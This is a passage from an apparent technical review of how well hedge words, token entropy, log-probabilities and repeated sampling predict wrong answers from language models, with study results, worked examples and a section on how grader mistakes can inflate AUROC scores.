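The 25 strongest harmful words include some that don't express doubt, such as "positions", "combination", "four" and "per". Some of these probably indicate the subject of the problem rather than uncertainty. Both models did worst on discrete mathematics, which includes counting and arrangement problems (58% and 55%, against 78% and 76% on algebra), so a monitor that flags "combination" may just be detecting counting problems. Longer traces are also more likely to contain any given word.

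Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict whether an answer was right. They scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. A network using the 25 words, hedging rate, length and tone scored 0.354 on Omni-MATH and 0.229 on HLE. Since the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the network classified at most about 68% of the Omni-MATH answers correctly. Networks that used the words without length did better than those that also used length.

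A far simpler rule came close, at 0.305 and 0.215. It marks an answer wrong if its trace contains any of the five most harmful words. A threshold on the model's stated confidence reached only 0.065 and 0.085. These comparisons probably overstate how well the words identify wrong answers, because the researchers appear to have picked the words using the same answers they later tested them on.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

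As with length, question difficulty could explain the link between hedges and errors. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by sampling 100 answers to each question from two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and comparing the right answers with the wrong ones. Relative to response length, the wrong answers contained more hedges, such as "perhaps" and "might", and more "thinking markers", the paper's term for "wait", "however", "alternatively" and "hmm".

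This is the best evidence that hedges carry information about the attempt as well as the question. It doesn't show that hedges add predictive information beyond length, because wrong answers from reasoning models were also longer in this study, and hedge density may rise with length. In Althoubi's test, hedge counts had no predictive value once length was controlled for.

Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the marker words and report F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and it depends heavily on how common each outcome is. If 75% of answers are right, a classifier that labels every answer as right has an F1 of 0.86. Judging how useful the words are therefore also requires knowing the models' accuracy on the same answers.

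### The hedge-to-verify ratio

A fixed list of hedges misses phrases that one model uses and another doesn't. In *SELFDOUBT*, the monitor described earlier that combines hedging with stated confidence, Pandey and colleagues build a separate list for each model. They also count phrases that signal checking, on the theory that a check may resolve the doubt. The procedure has four steps:

1. They asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when unsure and 50 that people use when testing an answer. They kept a word if at least three of the models gave it in at least three of their five runs.
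2. An embedding model turned each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings got similar numbers. From each group they kept the ten words closest to the group's average. The hedges include "possibly" and "maybe", and the checking words include "recheck" and "verifying".
3. They collected every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of 90 traces from the model. A phrase joined the hedge list if its embedding was closer to the average hedge than to the average checking word by a set margin. Phrases that leaned the other way joined the checking list, and they discarded the rest.
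4. For a new trace, the monitor counts the phrases from both lists and divides the number of hedges by one plus the number of checks.

A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases has a ratio of 6/(2 + 1) = 2. With five checking phrases, the ratio would be 1. The full score also uses stated confidence. Suppose the model's ratio averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A trace with a ratio of 2 and a stated confidence of 95% is half a standard deviation worse than average on hedging and one standard deviation better than average on confidence. Its score is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the system accepts the answer because the score is above zero.

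The procedure doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it requires some human judgment. Pandey and colleagues set the margins in step 3 separately for each model after looking at how the phrases were distributed. When they varied these margins from 0.5 to 1.5 times the chosen values, the AUROC varied by 0.126 for the ratio alone and by 0.025 for the full score. The monitor also can't detect whether a phrase like "let me check" is followed by a real check.

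These are the mean AUROCs over the study's 21 combinations of model and benchmark, 12 with full traces and nine with only summaries:

| Score | All 21 | Full traces (12) | Summaries (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio + stated confidence (*SELFDOUBT*) | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Length + stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
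| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

On full traces, the ratio clearly beats length, whether each is used alone or combined with stated confidence. On summaries, length plus confidence did better in six of nine cases, but the average gap of 0.010 could be due to chance. Across all 21 combinations, *SELFDOUBT*'s lead over length plus confidence is not statistically significant either. For customers who can see only summaries, counting hedges therefore has no demonstrated advantage over counting tokens. None of the baselines is a plain hedge count, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checking phrases contribute.

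The full score did badly with two models. Qwen3 4B's stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answers were right, and adding it to the ratio worsened the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries contained few usable marker phrases, and on one benchmark *SELFDOUBT* scored 0.640 for that model while length scored 0.827.

### Traces with no hedges at all

The clearest result in the *SELFDOUBT* study is that 96.1% of the 1,384 traces without hedges led to a correct answer. Overall accuracy was about 80%, so roughly 75% of the traces with at least one hedge must have led to a correct answer too. An answer is therefore very likely to be right if its trace has no hedges, but hedging is only weak evidence of an error.

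The pattern held in six of the seven models, whose accuracy on traces without hedges ranged from 90.3% (Qwen3 4B) to 98.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced only seven such traces and got four of those questions right.

One of the researchers re-examined the 54 apparent errors and judged only eight to be clear mistakes by the model. The researcher attributed 30 to the answer key or the automatic grading and considered the other 16 questions ambiguous. Excluding these 46 cases raises the accuracy to 99.4%. But this correction could only raise the accuracy, because the researcher did not look for wrong answers among the 1,330 graded as correct. Nobody audited the traces that contain hedges, and their accuracy might also rise after an audit.

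### Hedges in final answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the doubt that models express without being asked. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one missing a key detail. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level.

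Two of them then sorted the answers by wording. "Hedged" answers contain phrases like "I think" or "might", and "assertive" ones contain words like "definitely". A middle category, "qualified", includes answers with words like "likely" and all plain statements.

Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), but most wrong answers had none. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The three categories together had an AUROC of 0.56.

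Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Overall, the models got about 44% of these questions wrong. Hedging would be a less reliable sign of error in a more accurate model: if a model is wrong 5% of the time and hedges on right and wrong answers at the same rates as these models, only about 10% of its hedged answers will be wrong.

Leaving a key detail out of a question barely changed the wording of the models' answers. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 5.7% of their answers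 to incomplete questions.

The rating scheme may understate the signal a little. It puts "likely" in the same category as a plain statement, although Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found lower accuracy when a trace contained "likely". A monitor that also counts such weak hedges might score above 0.56.

### Short, confident answers

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026), from the same researchers as *SELFDOUBT*, ran a narrower test on a small model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. It kept only short answers for which the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, leaving 858 right answers and 2,161 wrong ones. Two classifiers trained on 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and the stated confidence itself, had AUROCs of 0.548 and 0.566.

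Keeping only short, confident answers limits what the result shows. Doubt is most likely to appear in the less confident answers, which were removed, and a short answer has little room for any cue. For Apple's model, the confidence limit probably removed few answers, because its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8. Still, the result covers only short answers from one small model that is nearly always confident, so it doesn't show that the wording of final answers is uninformative in general. The same test on three other small models gave 0.542, 0.591 and 0.641, so wording does give a faint signal for some of them.

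The team also tried the hedge-to-verify ratio on longer, free-form responses from the Apple model. It scored 0.543 on trivia questions and 0.590 on grade-school mathematics, and combining it with length was no better than using length alone. Agreement between five samples did much better, at 0.749 and 0.789. A method that works on the traces of reasoning models can therefore fail on a small model that writes little before it answers.

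### Does "probably" have a stable meaning?

A monitor that relies on particular hedges works best if each hedge means roughly the same thing every time the model uses it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and had another model judge how many contradicted it. They used the share that did not contradict the sentence as the measure of the model's confidence in it. For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it.

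These are some of the averages for Qwen3-32B. The questions in SimpleQA and PopQA are about obscure facts, those in HaluEval are about whether a response contains made-up information, and MMLU and SciQ are multiple-choice exams.

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
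| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The confidence associated with "probably" ranges from 0.58 to 0.96 depending on the dataset. On most of these datasets, it is much closer to the confidence for "possibly" than to the confidence for "probably" on other datasets. "Possibly" on SciQ is associated with far more confidence than "probably" on SimpleQA. HaluEval is an exception because the two words differ by 0.43 there.

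Other models show the same problem to different degrees. When Liu and Cohan used the averages from one part of a dataset to predict a model's confidence on another part, the mean error was between 0.08 and 0.16. With averages from a different dataset, it rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B.

The order of the hedges, from most to least confident, was less stable across datasets when "no hedge" was not counted as one of them. Leaving it out lowered the rank correlation between datasets in 11 of the 13 models, and for Qwen3-32B the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The most stable distinction is thus between hedging and not hedging, which fits the high accuracy of traces without hedges in the *SELFDOUBT* study. Even this distinction can fail. On SciQ, GPT-5's sentences without a hedge had an average confidence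 of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for its sentences with "most likely".

Hedges can still mark the weaker answers within a dataset even when their meaning shifts between datasets. On an easy dataset, for example, the average confidence is higher for every word. Because of this shift, no fixed rule, such as sending every answer with "probably" to a person, will suit all tasks. The study is also a limited guide to monitoring because its models were told to hedge and mostly ran with reasoning switched off, and it measured whether samples agreed with each other rather than whether they were correct.

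### Why traces and final answers might differ

None of these studies scored hedges in both the trace and the final answer of the same responses. They also used different models, questions and definitions of a hedge, so where the hedges appear may not explain the difference in results. The plain hedging rate in traces corresponds to AUROCs of roughly 0.54 to 0.65, a range that includes the 0.56 from ratings of final answers. Only the hedge-to-verify ratio is clearly better, and it uses word lists fitted to each model.

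If the difference is real, any explanation for it is conjecture. A model may write the trace before it has reached an answer, so the trace includes words like "maybe" and "wait" from failed attempts, while the final answer gives only the result. Summaries of traces contain fewer hedges than full traces, which fits the idea that a model drops expressions of doubt when it condenses its working.

Training may also play a part. Sadi and colleagues link unmarked guesses to evaluations that give no credit for declining to answer, which makes guessing the best policy. Graders may prefer answers that sound sure, and this pressure may be weaker on the trace. Reasoning training could also change how often traces hedge. None of the studies tested these ideas.

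A simpler explanation is that hedges become informative when the model has to give reasons, whether in a trace or elsewhere. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the study, four models labeled what teachers said in mathematics lessons and briefly justified each label. Words such as "might" and "could" were more common in the justifications of wrong labels. A classifier that saw only the justification told right labels from wrong ones with 81.1% accuracy, compared with about 54% for calling every label right, judging from the published precision and recall.

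This classifier also used words other than hedges. For the label that applies when a teacher repeats a student's words exactly, "verbatim" in the justification pointed to a right label and "rephrase" to a wrong one. The counts of doubtful words are also noisy. In one example, the model wrote that a measurement "might not be the whole volume", which the researchers read as a sign of uncertainty. But the model was describing the student's question, so the doubt was the student's. The method also worked less well on Claude 4.5 Sonnet (F1 of 0.75) than on GPT-5 and o3 (above 0.85).

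Researchers could test whether place or content matters by asking one model the same questions and comparing the hedges in its trace, its bare answer and a short justification. If hedges in justifications work nearly as well as those in traces, customers who can't see the raw trace could request a justification with each answer, which would add a few dozen tokens.

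## What do token probabilities and entropy reveal about errors?

Wrong answers tend to contain tokens to which the model gave a low probability. In most tests, statistics of the token probabilities predict errors with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85, and they take almost no extra computation where the API returns the probabilities. They fail when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability. Asking the same question again often doesn't help in those cases, because the model repeats the error.

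### The statistics and a worked example

At position $t$ the model gives each possible token $v$ a probability $p_t(v)$. The token entropy at that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when the model spreads the probability evenly. For an output of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, these are the usual statistics:

- **Mean entropy:** $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$
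- **Peak entropy:** $\max_t H_t$
- **Average log-probability:** $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t(w_t)$
- **Top-two margin:** the probability of the likeliest token minus that of the runner-up, at one position or averaged over all of them

Suppose someone asks when a painter was born and the model answers "in May 1912". The probabilities below are invented, with only three candidates at each position. The model picks the first candidate each time.

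| Candidates | Entropy | Log-probability of the chosen token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| in 0.90, on 0.05, around 0.05 | 0.394 | −0.105 | 0.85 |
| May 0.50, June 0.30, July 0.20 | 1.030 | −0.693 | 0.20 |
| 1912 0.98, 1911 0.01, 1913 0.01 | 0.112 | −0.020 | 0.97 |

The entropy in the second row, for example, is $-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030$. For the whole answer, the mean entropy is 0.512, the peak entropy is 1.030, the average log-probability is −0.273 and the average margin is 0.67.

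All the uncertainty is about the month, and averaging partly hides it. If the same three tokens were part of a 30-token answer whose other tokens each had an entropy of 0.1, mean entropy would fall to 0.14, while peak entropy would stay at 1.030. But a single harmless choice of wording can raise peak entropy.

Calculating entropy requires the probabilities of alternative tokens, while log-probability requires only that of the chosen token. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested five candidates per token but got only one from GPT-5.4. The entropy of a single candidate is always zero, so their entropy measure was useless for that model. On finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised the AUROC of their main token-based score from 0.621 to 0.721.

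### When entropy and error come apart

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, which is different from how likely the answer is to be wrong. An answer can be wrong when entropy is low or correct when entropy is high.

Entropy can be high even when the model's answer is correct. A model asked for the capital of Australia might begin with "Canberra" (0.40), "The" (0.35) or "It" (0.25). The entropy is 1.08, higher than for the painter's birth month, yet all three openings can lead to the same correct answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) raises this objection to token-level measures in general, noting that they take little compute but that a model may split its probability among different wordings of one meaning. In a reasoning trace, many high-entropy positions hold forking tokens such as "maybe" or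 "wait". Some questions also have several right answers. For example, the dataset used by Pawar and colleagues accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15 as the number of jurors in a criminal trial.

A model can make a mistake even when entropy is low. If the model had given "May" a probability of 0.98 and the painter was born in June, the entropy at that position would have been only 0.112.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how common such errors are on questions the model can answer correctly. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept trivia and search questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then put them in more natural prompts and collected the wrong answers. An error counted as certain if the model's certainty passed the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a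 sample with equal numbers of each.

Models were certain of their answers in 9% to 43% of the errors, depending on the model, the dataset and whether certainty was measured by the probability of the first answer token, the top-two margin or semantic entropy. These percentages exclude errors on questions to which the model never knew the answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes the same kind of error in Llama and Gemma models.

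Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, made the probabilities less informative. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

### Reading only the first answer token

For short factual answers, a monitor may need to check only one token position. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They calculated the entropy $H$ over the 100 most likely tokens at that position and converted it to a confidence score, $1 - H/\ln 100$. The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely.

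Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten extra samples and 0.700 for verbalized confidence. First-token confidence beat agreement by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six model-dataset pairs, so Gabriel and Wang say that it matches agreement. It requires about one eleventh as much generation as agreement does. Combining first-token confidence with agreement added only 0.021 on average, which suggests they mostly detect the same errors.

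Answer length explains little of this result. The correlation between first-token confidence and length was between −0.11 and −0.25, so length accounts for at most 6.5% of the variation in confidence. These correlations don't fully control for length, though.

The method suits questions like "Who wrote Hamlet?", where the first word of the answer commits the model to a name. It worked better on PopQA (0.875) than on TriviaQA (0.764), whose answers are longer and more varied. Gabriel and Wang did not test long answers. The score would probably be less informative for reasoning models, because they have often settled on an answer in the reasoning trace before the final response begins. The first token then has a probability near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

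### Does the shape of the signal help?

An average throws away the order of the entropies and how they are distributed. Several methods from 2026 try to use that information.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine mean and peak entropy in a Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). They first collect token entropies from earlier answers, ideally ones known to be correct. For any entropy $h$, $\hat F_0(h)$ is the share of those tokens with an entropy of $h$ or less. The score for a new answer is

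$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})},$$

where $\bar h$ is the answer's mean entropy and $h_{\max}$ its peak. Suppose 80% of earlier tokens had an entropy below 0.512 and 95% were below 1.030. The answer "in May 1912" would then score $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.95} = 0.87$, where a higher score means a greater risk of error.

The tests covered ten models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1, and eight question-answering datasets on trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Each of the 80 model-dataset pairs had 500 answers. The 16 baselines included answer length, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other samples. A version of CES that needs no correctness labels won 67% of its pairwise comparisons with the baselines, and its average rank was close to the best.

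The gain over a plain average is tiny, however. These are mean AUROCs over the eight datasets for the two models whose results the paper gives in its main table:

| Model | CES, no labels | Average log-probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.578 |

The lead of about 0.005 may be overstated, because the researchers compared 44 formulas before confirming this one as the best, and they measured performance on the same answers that supplied the reference entropies. They also found that the entropy distributions of right and wrong answers differed in shape in all 80 combinations, after removing the difference in means, but each test included so many tokens that even a small difference is statistically significant. CES is unreliable for answers of fewer than ten tokens.

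The order of the entropies may matter more in long outputs. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) followed uncertainty through the reasoning traces of five small models. For each trace, they calculated the average uncertainty in the early, middle and late parts, then fitted a straight line to the uncertainty values and recorded its slope and how well it fit. They trained a classifier on these features to predict whether the final answer was right. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less linearly in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

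The experiments used GSM8K and a set of small logic puzzles called ProntoQA. The main baseline was Self-Certainty, which averages how far each token's distribution is from uniform. The table gives AUROCs for a simple linear classifier.

| Model | GSM8K, trace features | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, trace features | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
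| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

On GSM8K, the trace features did clearly better than Self-Certainty for four of the five models. On ProntoQA, two models were near chance. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the features also beat a method that reads the model's internal computation and had scored 0.702 in earlier work. The comparison with Self-Certainty gives the trace features an advantage, because their classifier was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, while Self-Certainty uses no labels.

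Some of the 30 features also take a lot of computation. One type of uncertainty requires a gradient over all the model's parameters at every token. Half of the signals measure uncertainty about the final answer, which isn't yet available while the model is writing. Features that take less computation do nearly as well. A classifier using a single signal, such as token entropy, reached up to 0.78.

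In the tests by Grünefeld and colleagues, the classifier's AUROC on GSM8K was as high as 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. This could let a system stop a bad attempt early, although on grade-school problems 300 tokens may be much of the trace. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small network on the sequence of token confidences alone, using 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions per benchmark, all from R1-Distill 1.5B. Among windows of 64 tokens, those near the end of the trace generally separated right from wrong traces best. The network also beat a plain average over the end of the trace at every length tested. The two results are compatible, since Grünefeld and colleagues found that the AUROC kept rising as the classifier saw more of the trace.

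In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) tested more fairly whether order matters by training both kinds of classifier on the same labelled data. One kind used only summary statistics of the log-probabilities, while the other used the 20 highest log-probabilities at each position, in order. The best summary classifier had an F1 score of 0.430, and the sequence classifiers scored between 0.551 and 0.670. Length doesn't explain the best result, since length had an AUROC of 0.56 on the same test set and the best classifier had 0.72.

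The gap in F1 probably exaggerates the value of order. A coin toss would score roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on data with these error rates, so the summary classifiers seem to have failed outright on a test made up mostly of task types absent from their training. Shapiro and colleagues also obtained the probabilities in an unusual way, by running existing responses from public datasets through Llama 3.1 8B. The score therefore reflects how predictable the text was to that model, rather than how unsure the original writer was. One practical advantage is that a customer whose provider withholds log-probabilities could run an open-weight model over the answers instead.

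### Entropy over repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. The entropy formula is the same, but $p$ is now the share of samples that give each answer. If four of five samples say "May 1912" and one says "June 1912", the entropy is $-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.50$. If all five agree, it is zero. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer don't raise it.

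In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) calculated entropy over five sampled answers for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The AUROC was 0.643 for GPT-4o and between 0.750 and 0.799 for the others. By task, it was 0.680 on mathematics, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on instructions such as listing three colours in a set format. The last figure has little practical value because the entropy for those tasks was calculated from the results of a program that checked whether each answer obeyed the instruction, and an operator who has such a program can run it on the answer directly.

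Sampling several answers and measuring the entropy over them doesn't reliably rank errors better than token probabilities do, though researchers often treat this entropy as the stronger signal because it ignores wording. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score did at least as well as agreement among ten samples, and semantic entropy did worse than average log-probability in the two models that Villani and colleagues tabulated. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 methods on up to seven datasets with four models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Classifiers that used both token features and the variation between samples did best or tied for best in 11 of 26 combinations of dataset and model, more than any other group of methods, but they need labelled answers from the same task. The datasets had at most 200 questions each, and on every one the best method's margin of error overlapped with that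 of at least one other method.

### Errors that recur in every sample

Repeated sampling fails to detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error. They took the model's answer without random sampling, then drew 15 random samples. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent. They then tested how well different methods separate each kind of error, self-consistent or not, from right answers. The table gives mean AUROCs, calculated from the published results, over two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

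| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy detects errors much better than token probability when the samples disagree, but it does slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, which includes only errors that don't vary between samples, while correct answers sometimes vary a little. Token probability barely beats chance on these errors, so a model that repeats a mistake usually gives it a high probability too. This result is more informative because the definition doesn't force token probability to fail.

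The value of repeated sampling therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are self-consistent. In nine Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If the trend continues in newer models, sampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors. Tan and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes answers less random. A higher temperature would split some of the self-consistent errors into different answers.

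Pawar and colleagues sampled more randomly but still found that all samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the dataset. This range probably overstates the problem, because they grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, and two answers that differ only in a date or an amount can end up in the same group. On their financial summaries, where the figure was 99%, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 for GPT-5.4. A variant that uses the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.750 by picking up variation that the grouping had hidden.

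Token statistics can help identify some of the errors that grouping misses. Among questions whose answers all fell into one group, the median token-based score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers scored below the median right answer, compared with the 50% expected from a score unrelated to correctness.

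When a model repeats the same mistake across samples, a different model is a better check than more samples from the same one. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore added a second probe, which reads another model's activations while that model processes the answer. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

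### Confident loops

Reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage. Each repetition makes the next one more predictable, so entropy falls towards zero and log-probability rises towards its maximum. A monitor that treats low entropy and high log-probability as signs of a good answer will rate the loop as very safe.

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, explain why a more careful monitor has the same problem. It adds up the difference between each token's log-probability and its expected value, and raises an alarm when the total drifts too far. When the model samples from its own distribution, the expected log-probability is $\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v) = -H_t$, so the difference is

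$$D_t = \ln p_t(w_t) + H_t.$$

The average of $D_t$ is zero by construction. In the birth-month example, $D_t$ is 0.337 if the model draws "May", −0.174 if it draws "June" and −0.579 if it draws "July". Weighted by their probabilities, these values sum to zero whichever month is correct. When the model is stuck in a loop, each chosen token has a probability close to 1, so both terms of $D_t$ are almost zero and the total barely changes.

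Ettifouri and colleagues tested this on synthetic token streams built to resemble normal text, loops and other patterns, with 100 streams of each type. The monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the normal streams but only 42% of the loops. Their replacement, which combines jumps in entropy with a measure of repeated text, caught every loop and flagged no normal streams. The researchers designed the streams to isolate the mechanism, so these figures illustrate it but don't predict performance on real text.

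Loops were rare when a real model, R1-Distill 1.5B, was tested on 100 GSM8K problems. Without the new monitor, the standard version produced no severe loops and a version compressed to 4-bit numbers produced one. The model more often failed to finish, and up to 49% of the compressed version's wrong traces used the entire 2,048-token budget. After calibration, about 60% of the new monitor's alarms were on traces that failed, while 38% of all traces failed.

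Reasoning models loop much more often on harder problems and at lower sampling temperatures. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on AIME competition problems and counted a response as looping if one long phrase appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, R1-Distill 1.5B looped in 76% of responses and the 32B version in 37%. Raising the temperature largely removed the loops. The model's probabilities looked fairly normal when a loop began and became more concentrated as it continued. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes repetition as a low-entropy state that is hard to leave.

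A brief rise in entropy may warn that a model is starting to loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) compared 50 looping and 50 normal samples and found that high-entropy tokens were most frequent at the onset of repetition. Averaging entropy over the whole trace would hide this rise, because many low-entropy tokens follow it.

Counting repeated text is a more direct check, and it needs no token probabilities. The count has to be strict because mathematical reasoning often reuses phrases. Ettifouri and colleagues found that a general measure of repeated phrases exceeded 0.6 even on correct answers, so they measured the longest block repeated back to back instead. Customers need access to the raw trace to run this check on it.

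## How much of the measured success comes from flawed evaluation?

Some of the measured success comes from flawed evaluation, mostly in tests with free-form answers. Many of those tests use automatic graders that mark correct answers wrong for being long, so a monitor that treats long answers as risky scores better than it should. Multiple-choice and numerical questions largely avoid this problem. Even when the grading is sound, much of a monitor's score may come from answer length. Mean token entropy keeps most of its predictive power after controlling for length, but hedge counts lose most or all of theirs.

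### How a grader's mistakes can favour a monitor

Calculating AUROC requires knowing which answers are right. For free-form answers, this usually means using an automatic grader, which compares each answer with a reference answer and sometimes makes mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that how much these mistakes distort AUROC depends on whether they are related to the monitor's scores.

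Suppose they are unrelated, so that the grader is just as likely to misjudge an answer the monitor trusts as one it considers risky. Let $A$ be the monitor's true AUROC, $p$ the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $q$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive then simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (p + q - 1)(A - 0.5).$$

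If $p = 1$ and $q = 2/3$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.70, and a true AUROC of 0.65 is measured as 0.60. Every monitor's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of monitors stays the same as long as $p + q$ is greater than 1.

Grading mistakes that correlate with the monitor's risk score are worse than random ones. If the grader tends to mark correct answers wrong when the monitor rates them risky, the monitor's AUROC is too high, because predicting the grader's mistakes counts as success. The AUROC is too low if the grader tends to make this mistake on answers the monitor rates safe. The error differs between monitors, so it can change their ranking, and testing on more answers doesn't remove it.

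Take 500 short and 500 long answers, and suppose that 20% of each group are wrong. Length then carries no information about errors, and its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose that the grader also fails a quarter of the correct long answers:

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 400 | 100 |
| Long answers | 300 | 200 |

An answer marked wrong is long with probability 200/300, and an answer marked right is short with probability 400/700. In a random pair of one answer marked wrong and one marked right, the chance that the first is long and the second short is $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.381$. In another 47.6% of pairs, both answers are in the same length group, and these ties count half. The measured AUROC of length is therefore $0.381 + 0.238 \approx 0.62$.

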